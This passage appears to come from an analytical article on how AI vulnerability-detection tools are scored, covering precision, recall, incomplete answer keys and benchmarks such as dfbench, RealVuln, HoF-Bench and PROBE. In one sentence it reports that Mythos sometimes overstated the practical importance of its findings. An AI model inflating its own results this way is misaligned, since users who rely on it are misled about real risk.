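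curl's security team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities and gave each a CVE number, as Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, describes. All six were of low severity, and the developers fixed them in the release at the start of September. Fort does not explain what happened to the other 23 reports. They may include ordinary bugs, duplicates and mistakes, so only the six count as confirmed vulnerabilities.

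The headline is a little unfair to the other tools. Codex Security and AISLE had both scanned curl before August, and curl's developers had fixed many of the problems they reported. Mythos had also found a vulnerability in curl in the spring. An empty list in August meant that those tools had nothing new to report, and AISLE sells the tool that did. The result is poor evidence of which system is best overall.

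The curl case is much better evidence that an empty list does not mean safe code. A key for curl compiled on 24 August could have listed the three vulnerabilities then waiting for announcement. By 28 August there were ten, including six found by AISLE. Those six would have counted as false positives against the earlier key, even though the people best placed to judge them accepted them all within days.

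### Why most unmatched findings still need checking

An evaluator still cannot assume that unmatched findings are correct. Many are wrong, and others describe minor defects or behaviour that the project does not regard as a security problem.

curl's experience with Mythos in May shows all three. The model's report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours on them and accepted one, with low severity. They judged another to be an ordinary bug. The remaining three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team classed them as false positives.

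Whether those three findings count as bugs depends on the project's threat model. The shortcomings exist, but the curl project expects programs that use curl to allow for them. One of Echo's findings was similarly ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it because the documentation already covered the behaviour, while Mythos rated it High and GLM-5.3 rated it Critical. Echo's own validation rated it Low. In such cases, two scorers could agree on what the code does and still disagree about whether the behaviour is an unlisted bug.

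A fix also doesn't prove that a bug was a vulnerability. Stenberg estimates that AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, but only about a dozen or more CVEs. In an earlier period, AISLE counted 24 code changes and five CVEs from its own findings and called all 29 valid. All 29 may well be real bugs, but only the five with CVEs are confirmed vulnerabilities. If an evaluator added every fixed bug to a security answer key, most of the entries wouldn't belong there.

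The share of reports that people accept varies enormously:

| Reports | Number | Accepted | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos on curl, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | curl's security team |
| Trail of Bits on curl, June 2026 | 22 | 1 | curl's security team |
| AISLE on curl, August 2026 | 29 | 6 | curl's security team |
| Mythos Preview on 281 projects | 1,900 | 1,726 | Outside security firms |

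The rows are not directly comparable. The 22 issues from Trail of Bits, which was working with OpenAI, varied in severity, and Stenberg gave the figure only a week after the review ended. The outside firms also judged whether each finding was a real vulnerability without necessarily applying each project's own threat model. Curl is one of the most thoroughly audited programs of its kind, so most of its easy-to-find bugs are gone. Findings in a less audited project are probably more likely to be real.

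Companies' experience falls between these extremes. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had a false positive rate of about 30% when it used Mythos and two other models on its own products. The rate fell once the models had more information about the environment they were searching. Another firm, XBOW, found that Mythos sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

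Someone has to check each unmatched finding before it can count as a mistake or a discovery, and there are often too many to check. Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidates in the 281 projects. Outside firms confirmed most of the 1,900 they reviewed, but those may not be typical of the rest. As of May, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

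## Precision when unmatched reports may be correct

In the running example, 6 of 20 findings match the answer key, so measured precision is 30%. If a reviewer confirms that 3 of the 14 unmatched findings are real bugs, precision rises to 9 of 20, or 45%. Reviewing unmatched findings can raise the figure but never lower it, so evaluators often describe measured precision as a lower bound.

### Conditions for the lower bound

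The bound can fail if some matched findings are wrong. Suppose 2 of the 6 matches describe harmless code that happens to be next to a listed bug, and none of the unmatched findings is real. Then only 4 of the 20 findings are correct, so the true precision is 20%, below the measured 30%. The bound holds as long as the incorrect matches don't outnumber the real bugs among the unmatched findings.

Chance matches are most likely when a scoring rule relies on location and a tool reports many findings. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), which covers finding weaknesses in self-driving software, credits any finding within 10 lines of a listed location. It presents the resulting precision as a lower bound because every unconfirmed finding counts as false. But it also notes that a tool that reports densely in the right files will match some locations by chance, and it estimates how much recall that volume alone would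 produce. These chance matches also raise measured precision, so the bound is least reliable for the tools that report most.

Evaluators also have to count duplicates consistently. Suppose the system in the example reports one of its six listed bugs five times. Counting every report gives 10 matches out of 24, or 42%, while merging repeats gives 6 out of 20, or 30%. Either count is legitimate, but 42% is not a lower bound on the share of *distinct* findings that are correct, because that share is 30% if none of the 14 unmatched findings is real.

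Measured precision can rank systems wrongly even when it is a valid lower bound. Two systems with a measured precision of 30% could have true precisions of 30% and 80%, in which case the measurement understates only the better system's precision.

### Three precision figures for one tool

*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests nine set-ups of security tools on the Snyk VulnBench 2.0 benchmark. One of the tools is Snyk Code, a static analyser made by Snyk, which employs all the authors.

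The benchmark has 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications, none of them taken from advisories. Some were already in applications that developers had made vulnerable on purpose for demonstrations. The researchers planted the others with the help of AI models, then confirmed every bug with a working exploit. The tools received no description of the bugs. To match, a finding must name the right bug class and, for most entries, point to within two lines of both the place where an attacker's input enters and the place where it does harm.

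Snyk Code made 425 findings, of which 89 matched. Tal and colleagues give three figures for its precision:

| Method | Snyk Code's precision |
| --- | --- |
| All findings pooled | 20.9% (89 of 425) |
| Average over the 20 applications | 54.9% |
| Pooled, counting only the 14 bug classes in the key | 69% (89 of 129) |

The first two figures differ because a few applications had so many findings that they dominate the pooled count. Suppose one application has 4 matches in 5 findings and another has 6 matches in 95. Their average precision is 43%, but their pooled precision is 10%. Pooled precision is the share of matches among all the findings someone would have to read, while average precision describes a typical application.

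The 69% leaves out findings of kinds that the key was not meant to cover. Of Snyk Code's 336 unmatched findings, 195 were hard-coded credentials, such as passwords written into the code. These may be real problems, but they are not among the 14 classes. Leaving them out keeps them from counting as errors but doesn't establish whether they are real.

Comparisons between tools depend on whether precision covers all findings or only those in the scored classes. Of the 114 findings from Claude Code's security review, running Opus 5 at very high effort, 85 matched (74.6%), which is 54 points above Snyk Code's pooled figure. Within the scored classes, precision is 81% for Claude Code and 69% for Snyk Code, a gap of only 12 points. Most of the apparent difference therefore came from Snyk Code reporting more kinds of problem.

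A strict location rule can also make precision look low. OpenAI's Codex Security, running GPT-5.6 Sol, matched 34 of 267 findings, or 12.7%. It often identified the right function but gave a line slightly above the dangerous call. Allowing a difference of ten lines instead of two would add 37 matches and raise its precision to about 27%. Most of those 37 findings probably describe listed bugs rather than false alarms or new bugs.

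### Seven bugs missing from the Snyk key

Tal and colleagues also checked some of the unmatched findings. They grouped similar ones and found 23 groups reported by at least three set-ups from at least two families of tools. They reviewed 15 of these, excluding groups that Snyk Code had also reported and most groups outside the scored classes. AI agents examined each group twice, and an author made the final decision.

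Thirteen of the 15 reports were real, one was borderline, and one described intended behaviour. Five of the 13 overlapped with bugs in the key, and the researchers set aside another because Snyk Code had reported its root cause. They reproduced the remaining seven, all new vulnerabilities, in the running applications. One of the seven was in a demonstration application written by one of the researchers. The key omitted this bug even though a leftover comment in the application's code described it.

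The answer key was therefore incomplete, even though the researchers had planted many of its bugs themselves. The applications could still contain bugs that were there before the planting.

The researchers reviewed only unmatched findings on which several tools agreed. These are more likely to be correct than findings from a single tool, so the rate of 13 real findings in 15 can't be assumed to hold for all unmatched findings. There may also be more than seven missing bugs, because the researchers did not review findings reported by only one tool.

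The seven unmatched findings make little difference to the precision scores. Together, the Claude Code set-ups reported six of them. Even if Opus 5 at very high effort had reported all six, its precision would rise only from 74.6% to 79.8%. The precision of Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol would rise from 12.7% to at most 15.4%. The remaining unmatched findings could still change these figures substantially, but nobody has checked them all.

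The earlier *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) used Snyk Code's output as its reference set, a more basic limitation that it acknowledges. Its F1 therefore measured agreement with Snyk Code, and a model could lose points for finding real bugs that Snyk Code had missed.

### Testing on patched snapshots

Another approach is to test systems on code where a report should be wrong. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) does not measure precision, on the grounds that doing so would need a different answer key, such as labelled findings on code with no known vulnerabilities. A patched snapshot is an obvious candidate for such code, because the developers have removed the known bug.

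*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) presents VLoc Bench, a set of 500 tasks of this kind. Each task pairs the versions of a repository from just before and just after a security fix. The agent gets a general description of one type of weakness and can run up to 15 read-only commands. It then either submits a list of vulnerable files or states that it found none. It receives the same instructions for both versions.

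On the vulnerable version, the answer key is the source files that the fix changed, and the score is the F1 over files. If the fix changed three files and the agent submits two, one of them correct, its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.4. On the patched version, the correct answer is to submit nothing, and the score is the share of the 500 repositories where the agent submits nothing.

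| Model | File F1, vulnerable version | Patched repositories counted as declared clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 0.229 | 27.9% |
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 0.221 | 19.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.152 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.048 | 74.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.024 | 86.8% |
| Granite-4.0-1B | 0.000 | 100.0% |

At default effort, GPT-5.5 was among the best at finding the vulnerable files, but it also submitted at least one file for about 404 of the 500 patched repositories. GPT-5 Nano submitted files for only about 66 of them, but it found almost nothing on the vulnerable versions. Granite-4.0-1B has the best result in the last column because it never reported anything on patched code, but it also never found a bug.

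The last column also counts silence of any kind. If an agent runs out of commands, refuses the task or hits a technical error, the benchmark records the repository as declared clean. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their breakdown of failures on the vulnerable versions shows how much it matters. For seven models, it is possible to compare how often they submitted no files before and after the fix:

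| Model | No files submitted, vulnerable version | No files submitted, patched version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Antares-3B | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| CodeScout-14B | 58.9% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% | 74.5% |

Apart from GLM-5.2, these models submitted nothing about as often before the fix as after it. This is to be expected if they rarely find the listed bug, since removing a bug they had not noticed gives them no reason to change their answer. Qwen3.5-122B scores 75% on patched code, but it usually submitted nothing even when the bug was there, mostly because it ran out of commands. GLM-5.2 submitted nothing roughly twice as often after the fix, which is much better evidence that it recognised the repairs.

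A report on a patched repository may also be correct. Priyanshu and colleagues concede that the patched version shows only that developers have removed the recorded bug, "not that no other vulnerability exists". Many of these repositories are large, and the agent is looking for a type of weakness, so it may well find another example. GPT-5.5's 404 reports are therefore an upper limit on the number of repositories where it was wrong. The score has the same flaw as measured precision, because it treats reports of unlisted bugs as errors.

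OpenSSF's older benchmark avoids much of this problem by counting an alarm as false only if it is about the listed bug and persists after the fix. depthfirst does something similar in another part of dfbench, its private test. The agent receives a list of known vulnerabilities, moves to a later version of the code, and must decide which the developers have fixed. depthfirst found that models did worse at this when they reasoned for longer, because their reasoning led them to conclude that some flaw must remain. Since the question is about particular bugs, other bugs in the repository can't explain the errors, although an incomplete fix could.

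### How dfbench decides that a file is clean

depthfirst measures precision on 27 of dfbench's 253 examples. It looks for files where the answer key is probably complete, and counts only the findings in those files.

Each file contains a known vulnerability, so an agent can't get a good score by reporting nothing. depthfirst also requires that nobody has reported another vulnerability around that location for nine months after the disclosed fix, that the file has not changed, and that the repository has at least 10,000 stars. The reasoning is that a disclosed bug draws other people to the same code, especially in popular projects, so someone would probably have reported any other bugs in the file by then.

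To support this, depthfirst estimated how likely a quiet file is to contain another bug. With S(t) standing for the share of files that are still quiet, its formula is:

Pr(E | quiet for t days) = 1 − (1 − π) / S(t)

- **t** is the number of days since the fix for the known bug.
- **E** is the event that the file contained another vulnerability at the time of that fix.
- **π** is the probability of E before any time has passed. depthfirst sets it at 0.1, or 10%.
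- **S(t)** is the probability that nobody has disclosed another vulnerability in the file within t days.

The formula works because a file without another bug never has one reported. These files make up 1 − π of all files, and therefore (1 − π) / S(t) of the files with no other bug reported by time t. The other files in that group contain an unreported bug.

depthfirst estimated S(t) from public records of 11,965 vulnerabilities, using no more than one from each repository. In 425 cases, someone later disclosed another vulnerability in the same file. depthfirst counted it only if the age of the vulnerable lines suggested that it was already there at the time of the first fix. Since it could follow some files for years and others only briefly, it used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method from survival statistics. At each disclosure, this method considers only the files still under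 observation, so a file with a short record doesn't count as one that stayed quiet for years.

### How much the 10% assumption matters

The 10% is assumed, not measured. depthfirst argues that the exact value doesn't matter because any value would produce the same downward trend. I agree about the trend, but the level of risk determines whether the answer key is complete enough to measure precision.

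The published counts give a rough idea of the effect. The 425 later disclosures are about 36 for every 1,000 files, which leaves 964 quiet ones. If 10% of the files had another bug, that would be 100 bugs, of which 64 are still hidden. The risk in a quiet file is then 64/964, or 6.6%. Other starting assumptions give very different results:

| Assumed share of files with another bug | Share of quiet files that still contain one |
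| --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 17.0% |
| 30% | 27.4% |

These figures don't account for how long depthfirst could follow each file, which varied. The Kaplan-Meier estimate does, and it would give a larger share of disclosures and so a lower risk, but the pattern would be the same. The absence of a disclosure lowers the risk by roughly as many percentage points as the share of files with a later disclosure, so if hidden bugs are common to begin with, they are still common after nine months without one.

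According to the text accompanying depthfirst's chart, the risk for repositories with at least 20,000 stars starts near 8% and falls below 2% after about 500 quiet days. dfbench accepts files after about 270 days and from repositories with half as many stars, so the risk for its files may be above 2%. The same text gives lower figures for all repositories together, starting at 4.4% and settling near 1%. This is hard to reconcile with depthfirst's statement that popular repositories have the lower risk after about six months.

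depthfirst also assumes that files in popular and less popular projects are equally likely to have another bug. If popular projects have more bugs in each file, their faster disclosures may simply reflect that, and silence would be less reassuring than the method implies.

### Whether silence still means absence

The estimate assumes that a file's chance of a new disclosure does not depend on the calendar year. depthfirst calls this its most contestable assumption, because AI tools now write and review much more code.

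Most people who searched these files for bugs in earlier years did not have AI tools. A system under test may be better at finding bugs than any of them, and would then report bugs they missed. If bugs last four years on average, as Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated for large projects, developers fix only about 17% of them in any nine-month period. Files with a recent vulnerability probably get more attention than average, but many bugs still survive much longer than nine months.

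AI searches can also make a lack of reported vulnerabilities better evidence that a file has none. Several AI tools have probably checked any popular file that went most of 2026 without a report, so that is stronger evidence than nine months without one in 2022. The same rule can therefore be too weak for older periods and quite strong for recent ones. Even recent periods without reports aren't conclusive, as curl's six new vulnerabilities in August 2026 showed.

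### Human review of the dfbench findings

The better evidence for dfbench comes from its first few runs, in which depthfirst's researchers reviewed every finding outside the answer key. They traced each reported attack through the code, checked whether an attacker could reach it in a supported use of the project, and compared it with the project's documentation and security policy. The corrections changed measured precision by less than 5 percentage points, and further rounds found no more real bugs.

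This check doesn't depend on the 10% assumption or the age of the data. It suggests that few of the unmatched findings in these files were real, at least for the models depthfirst ran. A stronger model could still find something new. Outsiders can't repeat the review because the examples are private.

The review also involves judgement. In one finding that depthfirst rejected, an agent noticed that a web framework keeps one page cache per running process. It inferred that two applications could share a process, so one might serve the other's pages. depthfirst classed this as a false positive because the agent never verified the crucial steps. Many of the other false positives also described the code plausibly but needed unlikely conditions, were based on a misunderstanding of whom the project trusts, or had little effect.

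depthfirst found that models with higher recall generally had lower precision. GPT-5.6 Sol kept searching and writing up possible bugs, while Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two and had higher precision. An incomplete key could produce the same pattern, because a system that searches more thoroughly also finds more unlisted bugs. The human review makes that an unlikely explanation for most of the difference here.

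dfbench also ignores findings outside the scored file, so an agent that made one correct finding in that file and 50 wrong ones elsewhere would have a precision of 100%. Each scored file is known to contain a bug, unlike most files in a repository. dfbench's precision may therefore be higher than the precision a developer would see across a whole project.

### Code that people have judged safe

An evaluator can have people label particular pieces of code as safe instead of inferring that code is clean. Pellew and Raza (2026) did this in *RealVuln* for 26 Python applications whose developers made them vulnerable on purpose. Their answer key has 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but aren't. In one trap, a login function passes a user's text to a database query. This looks like an injection bug, but the database library handles the text safely.

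If the labels are right, any trap that a tool reports is a false positive rather than a real bug missing from the list. The share of the 120 traps that a tool reports would therefore be a fairly clean measure of false positives.

But RealVuln's precision figure doesn't isolate the traps. A finding that matches nothing in the key also counts as a false positive:

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
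| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 92.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 49.8% |
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% |
| Semgrep | 20.5% | 17.5% |

Kolega.Dev's figures imply about 547 matches and 863 false positives. Even if it flagged all 120 traps, at least 740 of those false positives would have matched nothing. Its precision therefore depends mainly on whether the researchers had found all the bugs in the applications. They may have come close, since they labelled every entry by hand and the 26 applications total only about 20,000 lines, but the traps can't be used to confirm this.

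RealVuln's treatment of duplicates also weakens the lower bound. Some tools list several code locations in one finding. Such a finding can earn several true positives if its locations match different bugs, but it counts as only one false positive if none match. If a tool reports one correct finding that covers three bugs and one wrong finding, its measured precision is 3/4, although half of its findings are wrong. Pellew and Raza's choice is sensible, since the correct finding did identify three bugs, but it means that measured precision is no longer a lower bound on the share of findings that are correct.

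Pellew and Raza work for the company that makes Kolega.Dev, which ranks first under their preferred score, F3. F3 gives recall nine times the weight of precision. Under F1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first and Kolega.Dev ranks sixth. They disclose the conflict of interest and have published the labels and the tools' output so others can check them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built a much larger set of safe code that looks vulnerable. Its Deception Benchmark scores models on 9,695 samples, according to *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026). In most of them, a small change separates a vulnerable version from a safe one. In the others, whether an attack would work depends on the code's surroundings, such as a network rule that blocks it. The model has to judge each sample in a single pass.

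AWS discarded the samples that models classified easily and made others harder when models got them right. The benchmark is therefore good for comparing models on difficult cases, but its error rates are probably much higher than those on ordinary code. RealVuln's traps have a milder form of the same problem, because people chose them for looking suspicious. Neither set can show how many false alarms a tool would raise in a typical repository. That number also depends on how often such code occurs there.

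### Reporting something other than precision

Some researchers avoid calling unmatched findings false. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* reports only the share of findings outside the listed files, because the labels may be incomplete. That share barely changed after a second stage removed findings classified as unexploitable. However, it is hard to tell whether this filter improved precision without knowing which unmatched findings were real.

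Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, use the formula for precision but call the result "overlap". They studied tools that look up known vulnerabilities in a project's third-party libraries rather than find new bugs. Even so, an unmatched report may be correct, because the reference database may not yet include the vulnerability.

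The new name makes the claim more accurate, but evaluators must still choose between pooling and averaging. Mandl and colleagues average over four package ecosystems, which puts the service OSS Index ahead of the scanner Trivy, 80% to 78%. Pooling their published counts puts Trivy ahead, 75% to 72%.

Tal and colleagues also report the number of findings per matched bug, which was 1.21 to 1.34 for the Claude Code set-ups, 4.78 for Snyk Code and 4.80 to 7.85 for Codex Security. This is the reciprocal of pooled precision. For Snyk Code, 425/89 is 4.78 and 89/425 is 20.9%. The ratio describes how much someone has to read without implying that the unmatched findings are noise. It doesn't show how useful that reading would be, because a real unlisted bug and a false alarm count the same.

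Someone has to judge findings directly to determine how many are correct. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) classed as false 5,896 (92%) of the 6,442 warnings that 11 tools produced on 24 active projects. The false share varied widely between tools, and the lowest for any tool was 9% on C and C++ projects and 32% on Java projects. OpenAI's Codex helped label the warnings, and people checked a sample of its labels. Codex was also one of the tools tested, so any mistake it made in both roles could have improved its own score.

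Researchers can also use such reviews to improve the answer key. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on AI agents that test systems by attacking them, recommends that experts periodically review new types of unmatched finding, add the real ones to the key, and rescore every agent. Rescoring every agent matters because a bug added because one agent reported it may also be among another's unmatched findings. An agent tested after the latest review is still at a disadvantage, because nobody has checked the findings that only it made.

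## Recall measured against known bugs only

Measured recall covers only the listed bugs, but people usually want to know what share of *all* the bugs in a program a system would find. Recall can look more reliable than precision because unlisted bugs can make measured precision too low, while they don't enter the formula for measured recall.

In the running example, the system found 6 of 10 listed bugs. Suppose the snapshot also contains 10 bugs that nobody has listed. Recall over all 20 depends on how many of those the system reported:

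| Unlisted bugs found, of 10 | Recall over the answer key | Recall over all 20 bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 60% | 75% |

Recall measured against the answer key can be higher or lower than recall on all the bugs in the code. The two are equal only if the system finds listed and unlisted bugs at the same rate, which people assume when they treat the answer key as a representative sample. The listed bugs can differ from the others in some ways, as long as they are equally hard for the system to find. The assumption can therefore hold for one system and fail for another on the same snapshot.

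In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) rate AI systems by the share of their reports that prove correct rather than by recall, because "the vulnerabilities that a system misses in real software are unknown".

### How a bug gets onto the list

The steps that put a bug in the answer key, from discovery to advisory, each favour some bugs over others.

The search method matters because people and AI systems tend to find bugs in different ways. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports in open-source projects, found that 51.5% of reports of AI-discovered bugs came from reading source code. Of the reports in which AI played no part, 5.6% came from reading source code and 65.7% from ordinary use of the software. Most of these reports probably don't concern security, but an answer key based on older discoveries could be similarly slanted towards bugs that show up when a program runs.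 *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) acknowledges this kind of bias in Magma, a benchmark of previously reported bugs, because bug-finding tools may have originally detected some of them.

The people and projects behind the list of known bugs also change. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Six of the organisations that issue CVE records accounted for two-thirds of the increase. Among records that name a finder, 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never been credited before. An answer key compiled in 2026 therefore reflects a different set of finders from one compiled a year earlier.

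Finally, developers choose which bugs to fix, and an answer key built from fix commits leaves out the rest. By late 2026 they had fixed 82 of the 87 bugs reported by Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder, but only 629 of the 5,087 reported by Anthropic (12%). Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the age, severity and validity of their reports, so the gap doesn't show that developers prefer one source.

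### Easier than the rest, or harder

If people find the easy bugs first, the listed bugs are easier than the unlisted ones, and measured recall is too high. Measured recall could also be too low, though this is less intuitive. Researchers concentrate on well-known projects and on the parts of them that look dangerous. Earlier tools have already removed the easy bugs there, so the bugs that get listed are the hard ones that were left. Easy bugs may survive in code that nobody has searched.

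It isn't clear that searching depletes the supply of bugs. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. In their own data, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of that rise tracked the general rise in reports. But searchers had missed these bugs for at least a decade before finding them in large numbers, so a bug that was hard for earlier searchers to find may be fairly easy for newer ones.

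The best measurements come from ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses snapshots of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories from 1 January 2025. Its answer key has 2,457 bugs present in those snapshots that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI agents searched the snapshots without any description of the bugs.

No configuration found more than 20.8% of the listed bugs, and no more than 8.1% of any configuration's findings matched a listed bug. Yet a panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug, confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings in a sample. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a decision.

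The agents and the maintainers mostly found different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that handles only some supported inputs accounted for 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only on a particular platform or in a program's visual output.

Measured recall therefore depends heavily on the choice of answer key. GPT-5.6 Luna, at medium effort, found 7.6% of the bugs on the maintainers' list. But on average 57% of the findings from one Luna run also appeared in another, so its recall against a list of its own findings from another run would be 57%. Some of that gap would exist even if the maintainers' list were representative, because two runs of the same model tend to find the same easy bugs.

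PROBE doesn't show whether 7.6% overestimates or underestimates Luna's recall over all bugs, because that depends on how many bugs neither the agents nor the maintainers found. It does test whether agents are better at finding the kind of bug that people find early. If they were, their recall should be lower for bugs fixed late in the 18 months. Paina and colleagues found no such difference after allowing for the number of runs tested, and argue that recall probably carries over to bugs fixed later still. The test can't cover bugs that nobody ever fixes, and the languages they chose rule out memory errors.

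There is much less evidence for vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues warn that SecPRBench's bugs, all eventually disclosed and fixed, may differ from those still undiscovered. All eight of their models missed the same 23 bugs. If the models' misses had been independent, the expected number of bugs missed by all eight would have been below one. The benchmark includes those 23 only because someone else found them, and undiscovered bugs may resemble them more than they resemble the 242 that the models caught.

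Two tests with bugs outside the public record don't show whether recall on known bugs overstates or understates recall on all bugs either. The seven new vulnerabilities in Snyk's benchmark came from findings that several tools agreed on, so recall on them would almost certainly be high. In *MobileCybench*, agents found 19 of the 24 reference vulnerabilities (79%). Only one of the 24 was already a public CVE, so recall against a key built from public records would have been either 0% or 100%.

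### HoF-Bench: bugs that AI found first

AISLE, the company whose tool found six curl vulnerabilities in August 2026, built *HoF-Bench* from its own earlier discoveries. In July 2026 its public Hall of Fame listed 287 CVEs in 78 projects. AISLE's researchers chose repositories with at least five of these CVEs and kept the cases they could verify at a single vulnerable commit. This left 95 CVEs in eight repositories. Of these, 45 are in C code (OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server), 26 in PHP and 24 in JavaScript.

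For each CVE, the scanner receives one to seven target files, including the main vulnerable one. The researchers took these from the answer key, so the scanner starts with the right files but no description of the bug. The median total per CVE is 911 lines. A model reads the files and reports up to five findings, and further review rounds discard the weak ones.

A finding counts as a match only if it describes the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact as the CVE. A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, judges each finding without seeing which model wrote it.

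The researchers tested five open-weight models and five small commercial ones, none of them a frontier model. Each model made four passes over every CVE without a briefing and four with a generated briefing on what the code does and where outside input enters. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 CVEs (68%) in at least one of four passes, both with and without the briefing. The weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38 at best.

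Recall varied greatly by language. These figures are for four passes with the briefing:

| Language | CVEs | Median model | Best model | Missed by all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The mix of bug types doesn't explain the whole gap. Among authentication and authorisation flaws, which occur in all three languages, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript bug, compared with 3.0 for each C bug. The researchers suggest that C bugs more often depend on code outside the supplied files. The overall score of 68% therefore depends heavily on the mix of languages and would have been much lower on C code alone.

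These 95 bugs could bias recall in either direction. Those in OpenSSL and curl had survived years of human review, fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs) and static analysis, so they are hard to find with those methods. But AISLE's AI analyser found all 95, and the test scanner follows the broad design of another AISLE tool. The bugs are therefore probably easier for the scanner to find than those the analyser missed, which cannot be in the answer key.

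The researchers acknowledge most of this. They describe the set as a sample of one vendor's discoveries in eight unrepresentative repositories. They can't rule out training contamination, because the CVEs are public. Every test case contains a listed bug and nobody checked the unmatched findings, so the researchers report recall and make no claim about precision. No human audited the judge, which comes from the same company as several of the models it scored.

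All of them worked for or with AISLE, whose business gains from evidence that the bugs it discovered are real and that cheap models in a well-designed scanner can find them again. They disclose this interest and have published the data and raw output.

### Recall over repeated runs

The 65 CVEs are the total from four passes. Going from one pass to four added about 12 to 20 CVEs per model, and on average a single pass found about two-thirds of what four passes found. When a model found a CVE, it missed that CVE in at least one of its four passes 62% of the time. Running four different models once each would find 68 CVEs on average, slightly more than repeating the best model. All the runs in the study together found 85.

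A recall figure needs to come with the number of attempts. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six known bugs. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of its 18 attempts (28%), but it found three of the six bugs (50%) at least once. Either number could reasonably be reported as its recall, though neither is precise with only six bugs.

Repetition helps less when the bugs are easy or the matching rule is loose. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* ran five model configurations five times each on small applications and gave credit for naming the right type of bug. Of the 158 matched findings, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 unmatched findings appeared only once. Repeating those runs would have added few matches and many unmatched findings to review.

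### What hints change

Evaluators use the word recall for tests that give the system very different amounts of help:

| What the system receives | Example | What a high score means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The advisory's title and description | VulnGym | It can locate a bug that someone has described |
| The files that contain the bug | HoF-Bench | It can recognise a bug when it is looking in the right place |
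| A general type of weakness | VLoc Bench | It can find the files where that type of bug occurs |
| Only the code | PROBE | It can find bugs unaided |

Only the last of these resembles an audit of unfamiliar code, but the others can still be useful. A developer who has just read an advisory for a similar project may want exactly what VulnGym measures, and a company might ask a tool to look for one kind of flaw. However, a score from one row is weak evidence of performance in another.

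Scores on different benchmarks don't always rise with the amount of help agents get. The best agent on VulnGym's hardest cases found 23% of the advisories even though it was given their descriptions, compared with 68% in *HoF-Bench*. For VulnGym, Ji and colleagues require an agent to place both the entry point and the critical operation within five lines of the reference, so an agent can understand the bug and still fail. The two benchmarks also used different bugs and models.

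Varying the help a model gets within one test is more informative. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 triggered the listed bug more than twice as often with a description of the bug as without one.

Supplying files helps a system by telling it where the bug is and by giving it less code to read. PROBE isolates the second effect by dividing whole repositories into small groups of files and having an agent examine every group, which reveals nothing about where the listed bugs are. Luna's recall rose from 0.9% with one session per repository to 5.8% with a separate session for each group. Adding a summary of the project and extracts from related code raised it to 7.6%. Some of the benefit of the target files in HoF-Bench therefore probably comes from the smaller amount of code.

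### Why longer reports score higher

Adding a finding to a report can raise recall but can never lower it. In PROBE, the correlation between a configuration's recall and its number of findings was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship:

| Configuration | Findings | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, very high effort | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% |
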